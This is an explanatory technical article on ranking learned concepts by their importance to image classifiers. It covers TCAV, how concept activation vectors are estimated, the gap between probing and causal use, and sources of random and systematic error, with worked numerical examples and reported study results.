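# Ranking learned concepts by their importance to a model's output, and making the ranking robust to noise

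## What it means to rank concepts by importance

A neural network that classifies images turns pixel values into a score for each class. The pixels and the many thousands of numbers it computes along the way don't correspond to anything a person would name. Concept-based explanation methods describe such a network in terms people do use, such as stripes, wheels or a patient's sex. A concept here is any property that people can name or recognise, and researchers usually specify it by collecting example inputs that show it. Ranking concepts by importance means ordering them by how strongly the model's output depends on them. A ranking for a zebra classifier might put stripes above the grass behind the animal.

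Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. In one example, they tested how much a network's zebra class depends on striped, dotted and zigzagged textures. Later papers have reused this example. *FastCAV* (2025), which proposes a faster way to compute the same kind of vector, repeats the zebra test with polka dots and reports that the striped texture again influences the class.

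### From an image to a logit

A network is a chain of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Layers in image networks arrange their activations as a grid with several channels at each position, but the grid can be written as a single list. For example, a 14-by-14 grid with 500 channels gives 98,000 numbers. The final list has one raw score per class, called a logit, so the score for zebra is the zebra logit. A last step converts the logits of all the classes into probabilities.

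Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, split the network, which can be done after any layer, into two functions, one from the image to the activations and one from the activations to the logits. Only the second matters for concept importance, because it lets an analyst change the activations without changing the image and see how the logit changes.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, which are 2, 0 and 5 for a zebra photo, and the zebra logit is 6. Raising the first activation by 0.01 while holding the others fixed raises the logit to 6.004, a slope of 0.4. The same test gives a slope of −0.1 for the second activation and 0 for the third. This list of slopes, (0.4, −0.1, 0), is the gradient of the zebra logit for that photo. Software computes all the slopes at once using calculus. The gradient describes only small changes, and it usually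 differs from one zebra photo to another. Here, small changes to the third activation have no effect on the logit, even though that activation is the largest.

Three activations define a point in three-dimensional space, and 98,000 activations likewise define a point in 98,000-dimensional space. Moving along a direction in this activation space changes the activations in fixed proportions, for example raising the first by two units for every unit the second falls. We can use the gradient to calculate how fast the logit changes along any direction. So if a direction represented stripes, we could measure how a small increase in stripes affects the zebra logit.

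Treating a concept as a direction relies on an assumption that *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis. This assumption may not hold for every concept. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) warn in *ICON decomposition* that methods built on it may underestimate the importance of a concept that the network stores nonlinearly.

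### Encoded, used, used more

Stripes rank above dots in importance to the zebra class if the zebra logit changes more when the activations move along the stripe direction than when they move along the dot direction. This comparison is easily confused with two other questions that don't rank the concepts: whether one can tell from the activations that an image has stripes, and whether moving the activations along the stripe direction changes the zebra logit at all.

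*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a concept that a network encodes from one that it uses for its prediction. To test whether a network encodes stripes, for example, an analyst trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell striped images from others by their activations alone. High accuracy on new images is good evidence that the activations contain this information, but it does not show that later layers use it.

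*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that takes three digits and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units: the first adds the first two digits, the second adds all three, and the third copies the last digit. The output copies the second unit and does not use the other two. For the digits 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe reads the 5 and the 4 perfectly, but overwriting both with any other values would leave the output at 9.

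Trained networks can also encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present 78 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were about as accurate on these models as on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of this information seems to come from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with, since probe accuracy was only 60 to 63 percent for models that started with random vectors.

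In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested importance more directly, by deleting information. They worked on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and removed one after another the directions from which a linear probe could recover a given grammatical property. Probes had identified the starts of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information raised word-prediction accuracy very slightly, from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Probes identified coarse part-of-speech labels with 92 percent accuracy, and removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy to 62 percent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90 percent. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removal, though six is a small sample.

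Rane and colleagues pasted a microscope-lens artefact into skin photographs and compared two classifiers. The first had trained on images without the artefact. The second had trained on data with the artefact in 40 percent of the melanoma images, and had learned to treat it as a sign of melanoma. By their measure, the early layers of both networks encode the artefact, but the encoding disappears about four layers before the logit in the first network and persists to the end in the second.

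The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that high probe accuracy does not imply causal relevance, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives each concept two directions, one for reading it from the activations and one for writing it into them. In this account, only the writing direction affects how the prediction responds.

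Knowing that a class responds to a concept is not enough to rank that concept against others. A concept's TCAV score for zebra is the share of zebra images for which a small step along the concept's direction raises the zebra logit. *GCAV* (2025) reports that at one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier that TCAV papers often use, every concept tried gets a high score for zebra. If striped, dotted and zigzagged all raise the logit for nearly every zebra image, the analyst knows that the class responds to each of them but not which matters most.

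A comparison also needs a common scale, which Rane and colleagues say the usual tools lack. Probes report accuracy for a yes-or-no concept such as sex and a different statistic for a continuous one such as age, with no principled way to reconcile the two. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Three textures make three pairs, while the thirty concepts that Rane and colleagues supplied for a brain-scan model make 435. And a ranking orders only the concepts somebody thought to include, a limitation that *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains to the participants in its user study.

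### One photo or the whole class

The gradient is computed for a single photo, so the most direct ranking applies only to that photo. Kim and colleagues call this a local explanation. They wanted a global one, which would apply to zebras in general, partly because local explanations of two images in the same class can contradict each other.

The ranking of concepts for a whole class can differ a good deal from the ranking for a single image. In the zebra example of *Best of both worlds*, the model relied mostly on stripes and on the presence of an animal, while a horse-like shape mattered for some images but not overall. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes a classifier whose three most influential zebra concepts were all stripe patterns. The same classifier labelled a photo as a llama when the zebras in it appeared very small, and the main concepts present in that photo were grass and sky.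 The class ranking could be correct and still not describe what happened in that photo, and treating the photo's ranking as the class ranking would lead to the wrong conclusion that the model identifies zebras by grass.

Ranking concepts for a whole class requires a rule for combining the results from individual photos, and the choice of rule can change the order. Suppose that in 60 of 100 zebra photos the logit responds slightly more to striped than to zigzagged, and in the other 40 it responds far more to zigzagged. Counting the photos in which each concept has the stronger effect puts striped first, but averaging the strength of the response puts zigzagged first. Both rules are valid, so readers need to know which one produced the ranking.

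### What people do with the order

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information they rely on, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Eighteen paid close attention to the order among the top features, and 16 checked the relative order of particular ones, such as whether salary outranked credit score in a loan decision. All but one thought that importance values from different methods were not directly comparable, which leaves the order and the sign to compare. The interviews concerned individual input features and explanations of single predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about concepts, but people are probably no more patient with a long list of concepts than with a long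 list of features.

Ranking concepts matters most in audits. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image network, although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. Someone deciding whether to deploy such a network would want to know how high gender ranks relative to other concepts.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues ranked only two concepts, a picture and the caption written into it. They built a dataset of captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. A network could classify by the picture, the caption or both. Testing the networks on pictures without captions gave an approximate ground truth, because a network that depended on captions would lose accuracy. For cabs, the picture mattered more in every network. For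 cucumbers, which concept mattered more varied with how reliable the training captions had been. TCAV scores closely followed this pattern. The researchers also showed 50 online workers saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced a prediction. Using the maps, the workers correctly identified the more important concept only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

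A concept's top ranking can also lead to laborious follow-up work. Rane and colleagues audited a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60 percent accuracy, and their method ranked sex as the most important concept. They retrained the network on data in which sex was no longer correlated with binge drinking, and accuracy fell to 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. If the method had ranked another concept first, they would probably have balanced the data on the wrong variable.

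### Unstable orders and wrong orders

A ranking is a kind of measurement, so it is subject to random and systematic error. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. In a concept ranking, random error changes the order from one repetition to the next, while systematic error produces an order that is repeatable but wrong.

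Suppose the zebra logit truly depends most on striped, then on zigzagged, then on dotted. Four repetitions of two faulty analyses might give these invented results:

| Repetition | Mostly random error | Mostly systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | striped, zigzagged, dotted | dotted, striped, zigzagged |
| 2 | striped, dotted, zigzagged | dotted, striped, zigzagged |
| 3 | zigzagged, striped, dotted | dotted, striped, zigzagged |
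| 4 | striped, zigzagged, dotted | dotted, striped, zigzagged |

In the middle column, the disagreement between repetitions is a warning, and averaging the places recovers the true order (1.25 for striped, 2 for zigzagged and 2.75 for dotted). In the right-hand column, every repetition gives the same wrong ranking, so averaging changes nothing. Perhaps every photo the analyst collected for "dotted" showed a spotted animal on grassland, so the direction partly represents animals on grassland in every repetition. The right-hand ranking is perfectly stable, meaning that it stays the same when the analyst repeats the analysis, but it is not very faithful, meaning that it does not match what the model computes.

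Whether an error appears as systematic error or as variation between runs depends on what the analyst changes between runs. If the analyst keeps the same dotted photos and redraws only the random contrast images, a bad set of dotted photos causes systematic error. If the analyst collects new dotted photos for each run, some of that error will appear as variation between runs.

Both kinds occur in practice. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a concept may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, which is enough to change its rank in many lists. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet. They then computed each concept's direction many times, typically 500, against different random images, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ consistently from the neutral value. This removed the "dotted" result, and "striped" ranked first among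 the concepts that passed the test.

Repetition would have helped less with a network that Rane and colleagues studied, which estimates people's age from brain scans. Linear probes on its output, with scores averaged over five training runs, ranked employment status first and sex second among the concepts other than age. But a statistical test that held age and the other leading concepts fixed detected no dependence of the output on either one. On a test set built to expose reliance on sex, the network's average error also differed from that on a matched control set by only 0.002 years. The problem is partly that a probe's accuracy was treated as a measure of importance. But several of the concepts that the probes ranked highly are also correlated with age, so an output that tracks age will carry information about them whether or not the network uses them. Scanning more people would not remove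 that correlation.

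## How a concept's direction is found inside the model

An analyst has to estimate a concept's direction, called its concept activation vector (CAV), from example images. Several methods can do this, and two of them applied to the same images can give directions that lead to opposite conclusions about whether the concept raises or lowers the logit.

### From example images to a vector

The analyst first collects images that show the concept, say 50 photos of striped things. The photos don't have to come from the network's training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its classes. Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30 images from a search engine, while *FastCAV* recommends at least 60. The analyst also needs reference examples for contrast, usually an equal number of random photos.

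The analyst next chooses one layer, runs both sets of images through the network and records the activations at that layer. Each image becomes a point in activation space, labeled striped or reference. The analyst then fits a linear classifier to these points. The classifier computes a score by multiplying each activation by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. The score should be positive for striped images and negative for reference images.

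The points where the score is zero form the classifier's boundary. Suppose a layer has two activations and the fitted weights are 3 and 4. Moving along (4, −3) leaves the score unchanged, since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so the boundary runs in that direction. The score rises fastest along (3, 4), which is at right angles to the boundary. This direction, called the normal, is the CAV. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), so that a unit step is the same distance for every concept. If the gradient of the zebra logit is (0.4, −0.1), the conceptual sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.16, so the logit rises by 0.16 per unit for a small step towards "striped".

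Real layers often have more than 100,000 activations, and an analyst may have only 100 images. With so many more weights than images, a linear classifier can almost always separate the images it trained on, whatever they show. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a CAV. A classifier should therefore be judged by its accuracy on images held out of training. In the Cambridge master's thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) ran this check with one set of random photos as the "concept" and others as the reference, and the classifiers learned nothing meaningful.

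### Formulas for the direction

The classifier gives an image with activations *a* the score *s* = *w*·*a* + *b*, where *w* is the weights and *b* is the bias. The label *t* is +1 for a concept image and −1 for a reference image. CAVs usually come from a linear support vector machine (SVM), which minimises the average of the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *ts*), plus a penalty on the length of *w*. Images with *ts* above 1 add nothing to the hinge loss, so only the remaining images, called support vectors, determine the direction. In very large layers, most images are support vectors. At a late layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, *FastCAV* counted 77 percent of the concept images and 98 percent of the random images as support vectors.

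Logistic regression replaces the hinge loss with log(1 + e^(−*ts*)), which never reaches zero, so every image keeps some influence. Ridge and lasso regression both minimise the squared error (*t* − *s*)², but penalise large weights differently.

Martin's preferred estimator needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activations of the reference images, *m*₋, from those of the concept images, *m*₊:

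*v* = *m*₊ − *m*₋

Two later methods give the same direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a pattern-based CAV, or PatternCAV, which uses a separate regression to predict each activation from the label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from all the activations together. The slope for activation *j* is cov(*a*ⱼ, *t*) / var(*t*), and with two groups the list of slopes is proportional to *m*₊ − *m*₋. *FastCAV* subtracts the average of all the images, concept and reference together, from the concept average. That overall average lies on the line between *m*₊ and *m*₋, so the result also points along *m*₊ − *m*₋, and scaling to unit length removes any difference in length. Evidence about any of the three methods therefore applies to the other two.

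Fisher's linear discriminant, an older classification method, shows how the difference of means relates to the classifiers. Its direction is

*w* = Σ⁻¹(*m*₊ − *m*₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies within the groups and how the activations vary together. If all activations have the same variance and no correlation, Σ⁻¹ only changes the length and the two directions coincide. *FastCAV* uses this to argue that in very large layers, with normally distributed activations, the difference of means also matches the SVM. Its authors call these assumptions strong.

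The reference images can show other concepts instead of being random. Kim and colleagues also trained these relative CAVs, for example with striped textures against a pool of dotted and meshed ones, because related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often have similar CAVs. Under the difference of means, the relative CAV for striped against dotted is the striped CAV minus the dotted CAV (before scaling), so whatever the two have in common cancels out. The sensitivity then compares the two concepts. If the zebra logit has a sensitivity of 0.5 to striped and 0.7 to dotted, its sensitivity to striped relative to dotted is −0.2, even though stripes raise the logit.

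### Why the best separator can be the wrong direction

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and stripes raise the first neuron's activation by 1 and don't affect the second. The difference of means is (1, 0). Both activations also vary from photo to photo for reasons unrelated to stripes, such as lighting. Let this noise have variance 1 in each neuron and a correlation of 0.8, so when it raises one activation, it usually raises the other.

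Neuron 2 alone carries no information about stripes, but it predicts much of the noise in neuron 1. Subtracting 0.8 times neuron 2 from neuron 1 cancels most of that noise. The gap between striped and reference images is still 1, while the variance falls from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. No other weighting separates the groups better, so the optimal linear classifier points along (1, −0.8), which is also the direction Fisher's formula gives.

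Let the gradient of the zebra logit be (0.5, 1). The sensitivities below use the vectors before scaling to unit length, and the accuracies assume normally distributed noise and equal groups.

| | Difference of means | Optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (1, −0.8) |
| Gap between the groups | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy at telling the groups apart | 69% | 80% |
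| Sensitivity of the zebra logit | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The classifier's direction separates the examples better than the difference of means, but it gives the opposite sign. Scaling it to unit length changes −0.3 to −0.23 but can't change the sign. The difference of means is the right direction for TCAV, because adding stripes to a photo raises neuron 1 and leaves neuron 2 alone, which raises the logit. Along the classifier's direction, neuron 1 goes up and neuron 2 goes down, a change that stripes never cause. The negative weight on neuron 2 is there to cancel noise, but TCAV treats it as part of the concept.

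Pahde and colleagues took this distinction from neuroimaging, where researchers had noticed the same problem in classifiers that decode brain activity. They define noise as anything in the activations unrelated to the concept's label, including the signals of other concepts. They prove that correlated noise can pull the weights of both logistic regression and SVMs away from the concept's direction.

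The classifier's direction also depends on the scale of each neuron's output. Multiplying neuron 2's output by 10 and dividing the weights applied to it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. However, the gradient becomes (0.5, 0.1) and the optimal classifier becomes (1, −0.08), so the sensitivity changes from −0.3 to 0.49. With the difference of means, the sensitivity is 0.5 in both cases. Pahde and colleagues show that rescaling a neuron rescales its entry in the mean difference by the same factor and its logistic-regression weight by the inverse factor. Standardising the activations before fitting removes this problem, but they report that analysts commonly skip that step.

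The difference of means assumes that the noise is the same in both groups on average. When it isn't, as when every dotted photo shows an animal on grassland, no formula can separate the concept from the noise, so a better set of images is needed.

### Tests on networks with a planted concept

Pahde and colleagues built datasets in which they controlled the concept. They added a timestamp to 1 percent of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20 percent of the hand X-rays in one age group of a collection used to estimate bone age. They also generated synthetic birds in ten classes. A single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, defined each class, and the other parts varied at random.

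They could produce the same image with and without the concept, so they recorded how adding it changed the activations and treated that change as the true direction. In VGG16, another image network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM at every convolutional layer and on all three datasets. The SVM separated the two groups better, as expected from the two-neuron example. This test somewhat favors the difference of means, because the true direction is itself a difference between activations, but that difference is also what people mean when they ask what adding a concept does.

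In the bird experiment each class has to depend on its defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from the neutral value of 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores at the maximum distance from 0.5, while all four classifiers the researchers tried fell short of it. In ResNet18 every estimator reached the maximum. This measure does not account for sign, so a score of 0 would count as a success just as much as a score of 1, even though a flipped sign is the error to worry about. The researchers also show individual cases in which the SVM's direction gave a negative sensitivity to a wing that defined the class.

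In the most convincing experiment, Pahde and colleagues used the directions to repair networks. They continued training each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the planted concept's CAV. If the CAV is accurate, the network should stop relying on the concept. They then added the concept to every test image and measured accuracy.

For VGG16 and the timestamp, the repair raised accuracy on these altered images from 28 percent to 37 percent with the best classifier and to 69 percent with the difference of means, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82 to 80 percent. For the brightened X-rays, accuracy rose from 50 percent to 70 percent with the SVM and to 75 percent with the difference of means.

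The other networks gave more mixed results. In ResNet18, logistic regression did better on the X-rays (74 percent against 67). The difference of means did better on the timestamp (73 percent against 60), but accuracy on clean images fell from 84 to 76 percent. On real band-aids in the skin photographs, the choice of estimator made no difference to ResNet18's accuracy. The evidence favours the difference of means for measuring sensitivity, most clearly in VGG16. None of these experiments compared a ranking of several concepts with a known ranking.

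### How much the choice matters in ordinary networks

*FastCAV* compared the difference of means with the SVM on eight image networks and 48 texture concepts. For each concept, the researchers computed 30 CAVs, each from the same 60 images of the concept and a new set of 60 random images. The difference of means was on average 46.4 times faster than the SVM, and up to 63.6 times. In the largest network, whose layers averaged 1.9 million activations, the SVM calculations didn't finish within four days.

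On the other seven networks, the two methods were about equally accurate at recognising held-out images, averaging 82 to 95 percent for the difference of means and 81 to 93 percent for the SVM. The difference of means gave much more repeatable directions. Its average cosine similarity between repetitions was 0.60 to 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

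Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design. The concept images stayed the same in all 30 repetitions, so *m*₊ was constant and only the reference average could change. The SVM's training also involved randomness. Martin found that different random seeds could give surprisingly different CAVs from identical images, because the training procedure stops at an approximate solution. New concept images for each repetition would have been a harder test for both methods.

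To measure the effect on a TCAV score, Martin computed the score of "striped" for zebra 100 times at a late layer of Inception-v3, once for each combination of ten sets of reference photos and ten ways of choosing the training images. The standard deviation was 0.284 with the SVM, which is large for a score between 0 and 1. Averaging 100 SVMs with different seeds reduced it to 0.166, and using the difference of means reduced it to 0.085. At an earlier layer, the standard deviation was only 0.054 with the SVM and 0.012 with the difference of means. Larger reference sets reduced it further at the late layer.

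Within a single network, the directions from the two methods had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90. *FastCAV* takes this as agreement, and its rankings support that to some extent. For the class "ladybug" in GoogLeNet, both methods ranked polka-dotted and striped above zigzagged. (The researchers suspect that "striped" matters because many ladybugs sit on blades of grass.) But the two directions in the two-neuron example have a cosine similarity of 0.78 and give opposite signs. Even at a similarity of 0.9, the sign can flip if the gradient lies mostly along the part where the directions differ. A high average similarity therefore doesn't show that two methods will rank concepts alike, and an analyst who has computed both CAVs should compare the resulting scores.

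Fisher's discriminant is the best linear classifier in the two-neuron example, but it detected concepts poorly in practice. Averaged over ResNet50's layers, its accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 89 percent for the difference of means, and its similarity between repetitions was only 0.08. This is probably because it has to estimate the covariance of every pair of activations. With 100,000 activations, that means estimating about five billion covariances from 120 images.

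The difference of means can fail too. At one layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, it recognised a concept with 55 percent accuracy where the SVM reached 95 percent. *FastCAV* found that the two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points in 2.8 percent of its CAVs, with the SVM ahead in 1 percent and behind in 1.8 percent. *FastCAV* suggests that where the SVM wins, the two averages lie close together compared with the spread of the images. Strong correlated noise would produce that pattern even if the mean difference were the correct direction. But a small difference between two averages of 60 images is also hard to estimate, so the direction may instead be mostly noise. We can't tell from the accuracies alone which has happened.

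### Pushing the examples apart

*Adversarial TCAV* (Soni, Shah and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to make CAVs more robust, changed the examples and kept the classifier. It altered every concept image and every random input slightly, in the way that most increased the network's score for the class it already predicted. This step comes from adversarial attacks, which use such changes to fool a network. Here it was meant to move the two groups apart and so leave a wider gap for the classifier. The method then averaged the weights from ten fits. A second version also replaced the random activations with ones at right angles to the concept's activations.

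They tested the CAVs by retrieval, sorting test images by how well they match a CAV and counting how many of the right ones it finds. With "fins" as the concept and two species of shark as the targets, the ordinary CAV in VGG16 found 18 percent on average over 50 random seeds. The adversarial CAV found 77 percent and the second version 80 percent. With "tail" as the concept and two kinds of cat as the targets, the average rose from 52 to 81 percent, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 20.9 to 6.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract attributes that reduction to the second version, but its results table lists 6.4 for the first version and 12.9 for the second.

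These are large improvements in retrieval, though some of the added consistency probably comes from averaging ten fits, which also helped Martin's SVMs. It is less clear that the method suits TCAV. Changing a shark photo to raise the network's shark score moves the photo's activations in a direction that raises the shark logit. The "fins" CAV may then include some of that direction, and the shark class would appear sensitive to fins partly because of how the analyst prepared the images. Soni and colleagues did not test whether their CAVs gave more accurate sensitivities.

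### What a classifier's accuracy can tell the analyst

The classifier behind a CAV is a probe, so high accuracy shows that the layer encodes the concept, not that the network uses it. Pahde and colleagues constructed a simple case with two activations, in which the output is the first minus the second. Their concept raises both activations equally, so it doesn't change the output, but an SVM can still separate images with the concept from images without it. The correct sensitivity is therefore zero. The difference of means always gave zero, but the SVM's sensitivity varied with the direction of the unrelated noise, so the concept could look helpful, harmful or irrelevant.

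Martin found something similar in a real network. He trained a CAV for "banded", a texture of regular stripes, and used it to sort zebra photos by how well they matched. The sorting worked very well, but the TCAV score of "banded" for zebra at the same layer was 0, meaning that moving along the CAV did not raise the zebra logit for any of the photos.

If a linear classifier can't recognise a concept, Kim and colleagues' method treats it as one the layer hasn't learned, but the low accuracy may instead come from the reference images. Martin's classifiers for colours rarely exceeded 90 percent accuracy, possibly because random photos often contain something green or red too.

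## How a direction becomes an importance score

An analyst with a CAV for stripes still has to use it to compute a number for each photo, then combine those numbers into one score for the class. TCAV keeps only the sign of each photo's number, and taking the size into account as well can reverse a ranking.

### The slope along a CAV

Let *a* be a photo's activations at the chosen layer, *h*(*a*) the zebra logit that the later layers compute from them, and *v* the CAV, scaled to length 1. Moving the activations a distance ε along the CAV changes the logit from *h*(*a*) to *h*(*a* + ε*v*). Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity *S* as the change per unit of distance when the step becomes vanishingly small:

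*S* = lim (ε→0) [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*)·*v*

where ∇*h*(*a*) is the gradient. Calculus calls this a directional derivative. The second equality holds because the step changes activation *j* by ε*v*ⱼ, which changes the logit by roughly ε*v*ⱼ times the slope for that activation. Adding this up over all activations gives ε∇*h*(*a*)·*v*. There is also a remainder, because the slopes themselves change along the way, but it shrinks in proportion to ε² and disappears after the division by ε. For larger steps it can matter a lot.

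The software computes the gradient once per photo and can reuse it to test any number of concepts at that layer, multiplying it by each concept's CAV.

The TCAV score of a concept for a class is

TCAV score = (number of the class's photos with *S* > 0) / (number of the class's photos)

### Counting signs or averaging sizes

Suppose an analyst has five zebra photos and gets these invented sensitivities:

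| Zebra photo | Striped | Dotted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −0.01 | −0.2 |
| TCAV score | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.014 | 0.42 |

The TCAV score ranks striped first, while the average ranks dotted first by a factor of 30. Striped raises the logit more consistently, but dotted has a much larger effect on the inputs it affects. Someone who asks which concept the zebra logit depends on most strongly probably wants the ranking by average.

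The average also has a weakness, because positive and negative sensitivities can cancel. If a concept has a sensitivity of 0.5 for half the photos and −0.5 for the other half, its average is 0, although the logit responds strongly in every photo. Its TCAV score is 0.5, the same as a concept with tiny random sensitivities would get. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.5, which shows the dependence but not the direction of the effect.

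Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could take magnitudes into account, but they favour the fraction because it is easy to interpret across a whole class. *Best of both worlds* adds that nobody knows in advance what counts as a large sensitivity, whereas the fraction always lies between 0 and 1. But the fraction counts photo 3's sensitivity of 0.01 for striped as much as a large positive one, which is why Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth score.

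### Why the vectors need equal lengths

Doubling the length of a CAV doubles every sensitivity computed with it. This doesn't affect a TCAV score, because the signs of the sensitivities stay the same, but average sensitivities can be compared between concepts only if all the CAVs have the same length. If the analyst in the example had forgotten to scale the vectors, and the one for dotted had been 30 times as long, that alone would explain the difference between 0.014 and 0.42.

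Giving the CAVs equal length makes the steps equal in activation space, but equal steps can still change two concepts by very different amounts. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the two concepts are the network's inputs, *x*₀ and *x*₁. The output is 0.1*x*₀ + *x*₁, so the second concept matters ten times as much. One hidden layer stores the first input at a hundredth of its size, as *h*₀ = 0.01*x*₀, and the second unchanged, as *h*₁ = *x*₁. In terms of this layer, the output is therefore 10*h*₀ + *h*₁. The sensitivities along unit-length CAVs are 10 for the first concept and 1 for the second, which reverses the correct ranking. Raising the first concept by one unit moves *h*₀ by only 0.01 and the output by only 0.1.

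Bai and colleagues think such extreme scaling is rare in trained networks. In an experiment on bird photographs, they tried several ways of scaling the vectors and got almost identical results. But they only counted how many of the right attributes appeared among the top 30, 40 or 50 of 112, so attributes could have swapped places within the top 30 without affecting the result.

### What the first experiments tested

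Kim and colleagues checked the score mainly with the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. To get a CAV for the caption alone, they shuffled all the pixels outside the caption. For cucumbers, the picture's TCAV score and the network's accuracy on pictures without captions both rose as the training captions became less reliable.

This is good evidence that a TCAV score can track a change in what a network relies on, but weaker evidence about rankings, since it covers four networks and two concepts. The accuracy test is also imperfect, because a network that had learned both cues might classify pictures without captions well even if it relied on the caption whenever there was one.

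In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) ran a harder version of this test. They trained five networks with tags on 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the training images. Each tag was a letter in a coloured square that matched the image's class, such as a "Z" for zebras. They then tested the networks on wrongly tagged images, such as taxis with a "Z". Because the tag and the object point to different classes, accuracy shows which one the network relies on more. Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose, and it fell fastest for cucumbers.

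The TCAV scores were right for the network trained without tags. For the other networks, both the objects and the tags scored high, even where accuracy had dropped and the tag clearly determined the answer. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to TCAV counting signs, which is plausible because a tag that raises the logit a lot then counts the same as an object that raises it a little. Kim and colleagues' result therefore doesn't seem to extend to networks that have learned both cues.

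In the accompanying study of saliency maps, the workers did little better than chance. Each worker completed six tasks, each of which involved looking at four images with their maps and rating the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales. In more than half of the conditions, the two ratings did not differ significantly or were higher for the wrong concept. Whenever workers identified the right concept with one of the two types of map, they failed to do so with the other. These results count against both types of saliency map, but they don't show that people understand TCAV scores any better, because the workers never saw any.

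In the third test, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina, and discussed the results with one doctor. At level 4, the concepts that doctors use for diagnosis had high scores and an irrelevant concept had a low one. At level 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also had a fairly high score, which could explain why the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

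The case shows how a concept score can suggest a cause for a known error. The study didn't confirm the cause, which would require changing how much the network relies on the aneurysms and checking whether its grades improve. The agreement with doctors at level 4 is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a network can reach a doctor's diagnosis by other means.

### Where a slope misleads

Conceptual sensitivity describes how the logit behaves near one photo. Suppose *s* is the amount of stripes in a photo, measured along the CAV, and the zebra logit is 10 times *s* until *s* reaches 1 and stays at 10 after that. A photo of a very stripy zebra, with *s* = 3, has a sensitivity of 0 because the logit is saturated, meaning that adding more stripes doesn't change it. Yet removing the stripes would lower the logit from 10 to 0. If every photo in the class were this stripy, the TCAV score for stripes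 would be 0, even though the logit depends only on stripes.

Curvature can also make the slope misleading. Suppose that moving a distance *t* along the CAV changes the logit by *t*² − *t*. The slope at the start is −1, so the photo counts against the concept. A step of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.25, but a step of 2 raises it by 2.

TCAV also has a problem when all the layers after the chosen one are linear. The logit is then a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every photo. Every photo therefore has the same sensitivity to a concept, and the TCAV score must be 0 or 1 unless that sensitivity is exactly zero. The sensitivity correctly predicts how the logit changes over a step of any size, but TCAV counts only its sign and ignores its magnitude. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, point out that scores move towards 0 or 1 in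 layers close to the output, because the rest of the network is closer to linear.

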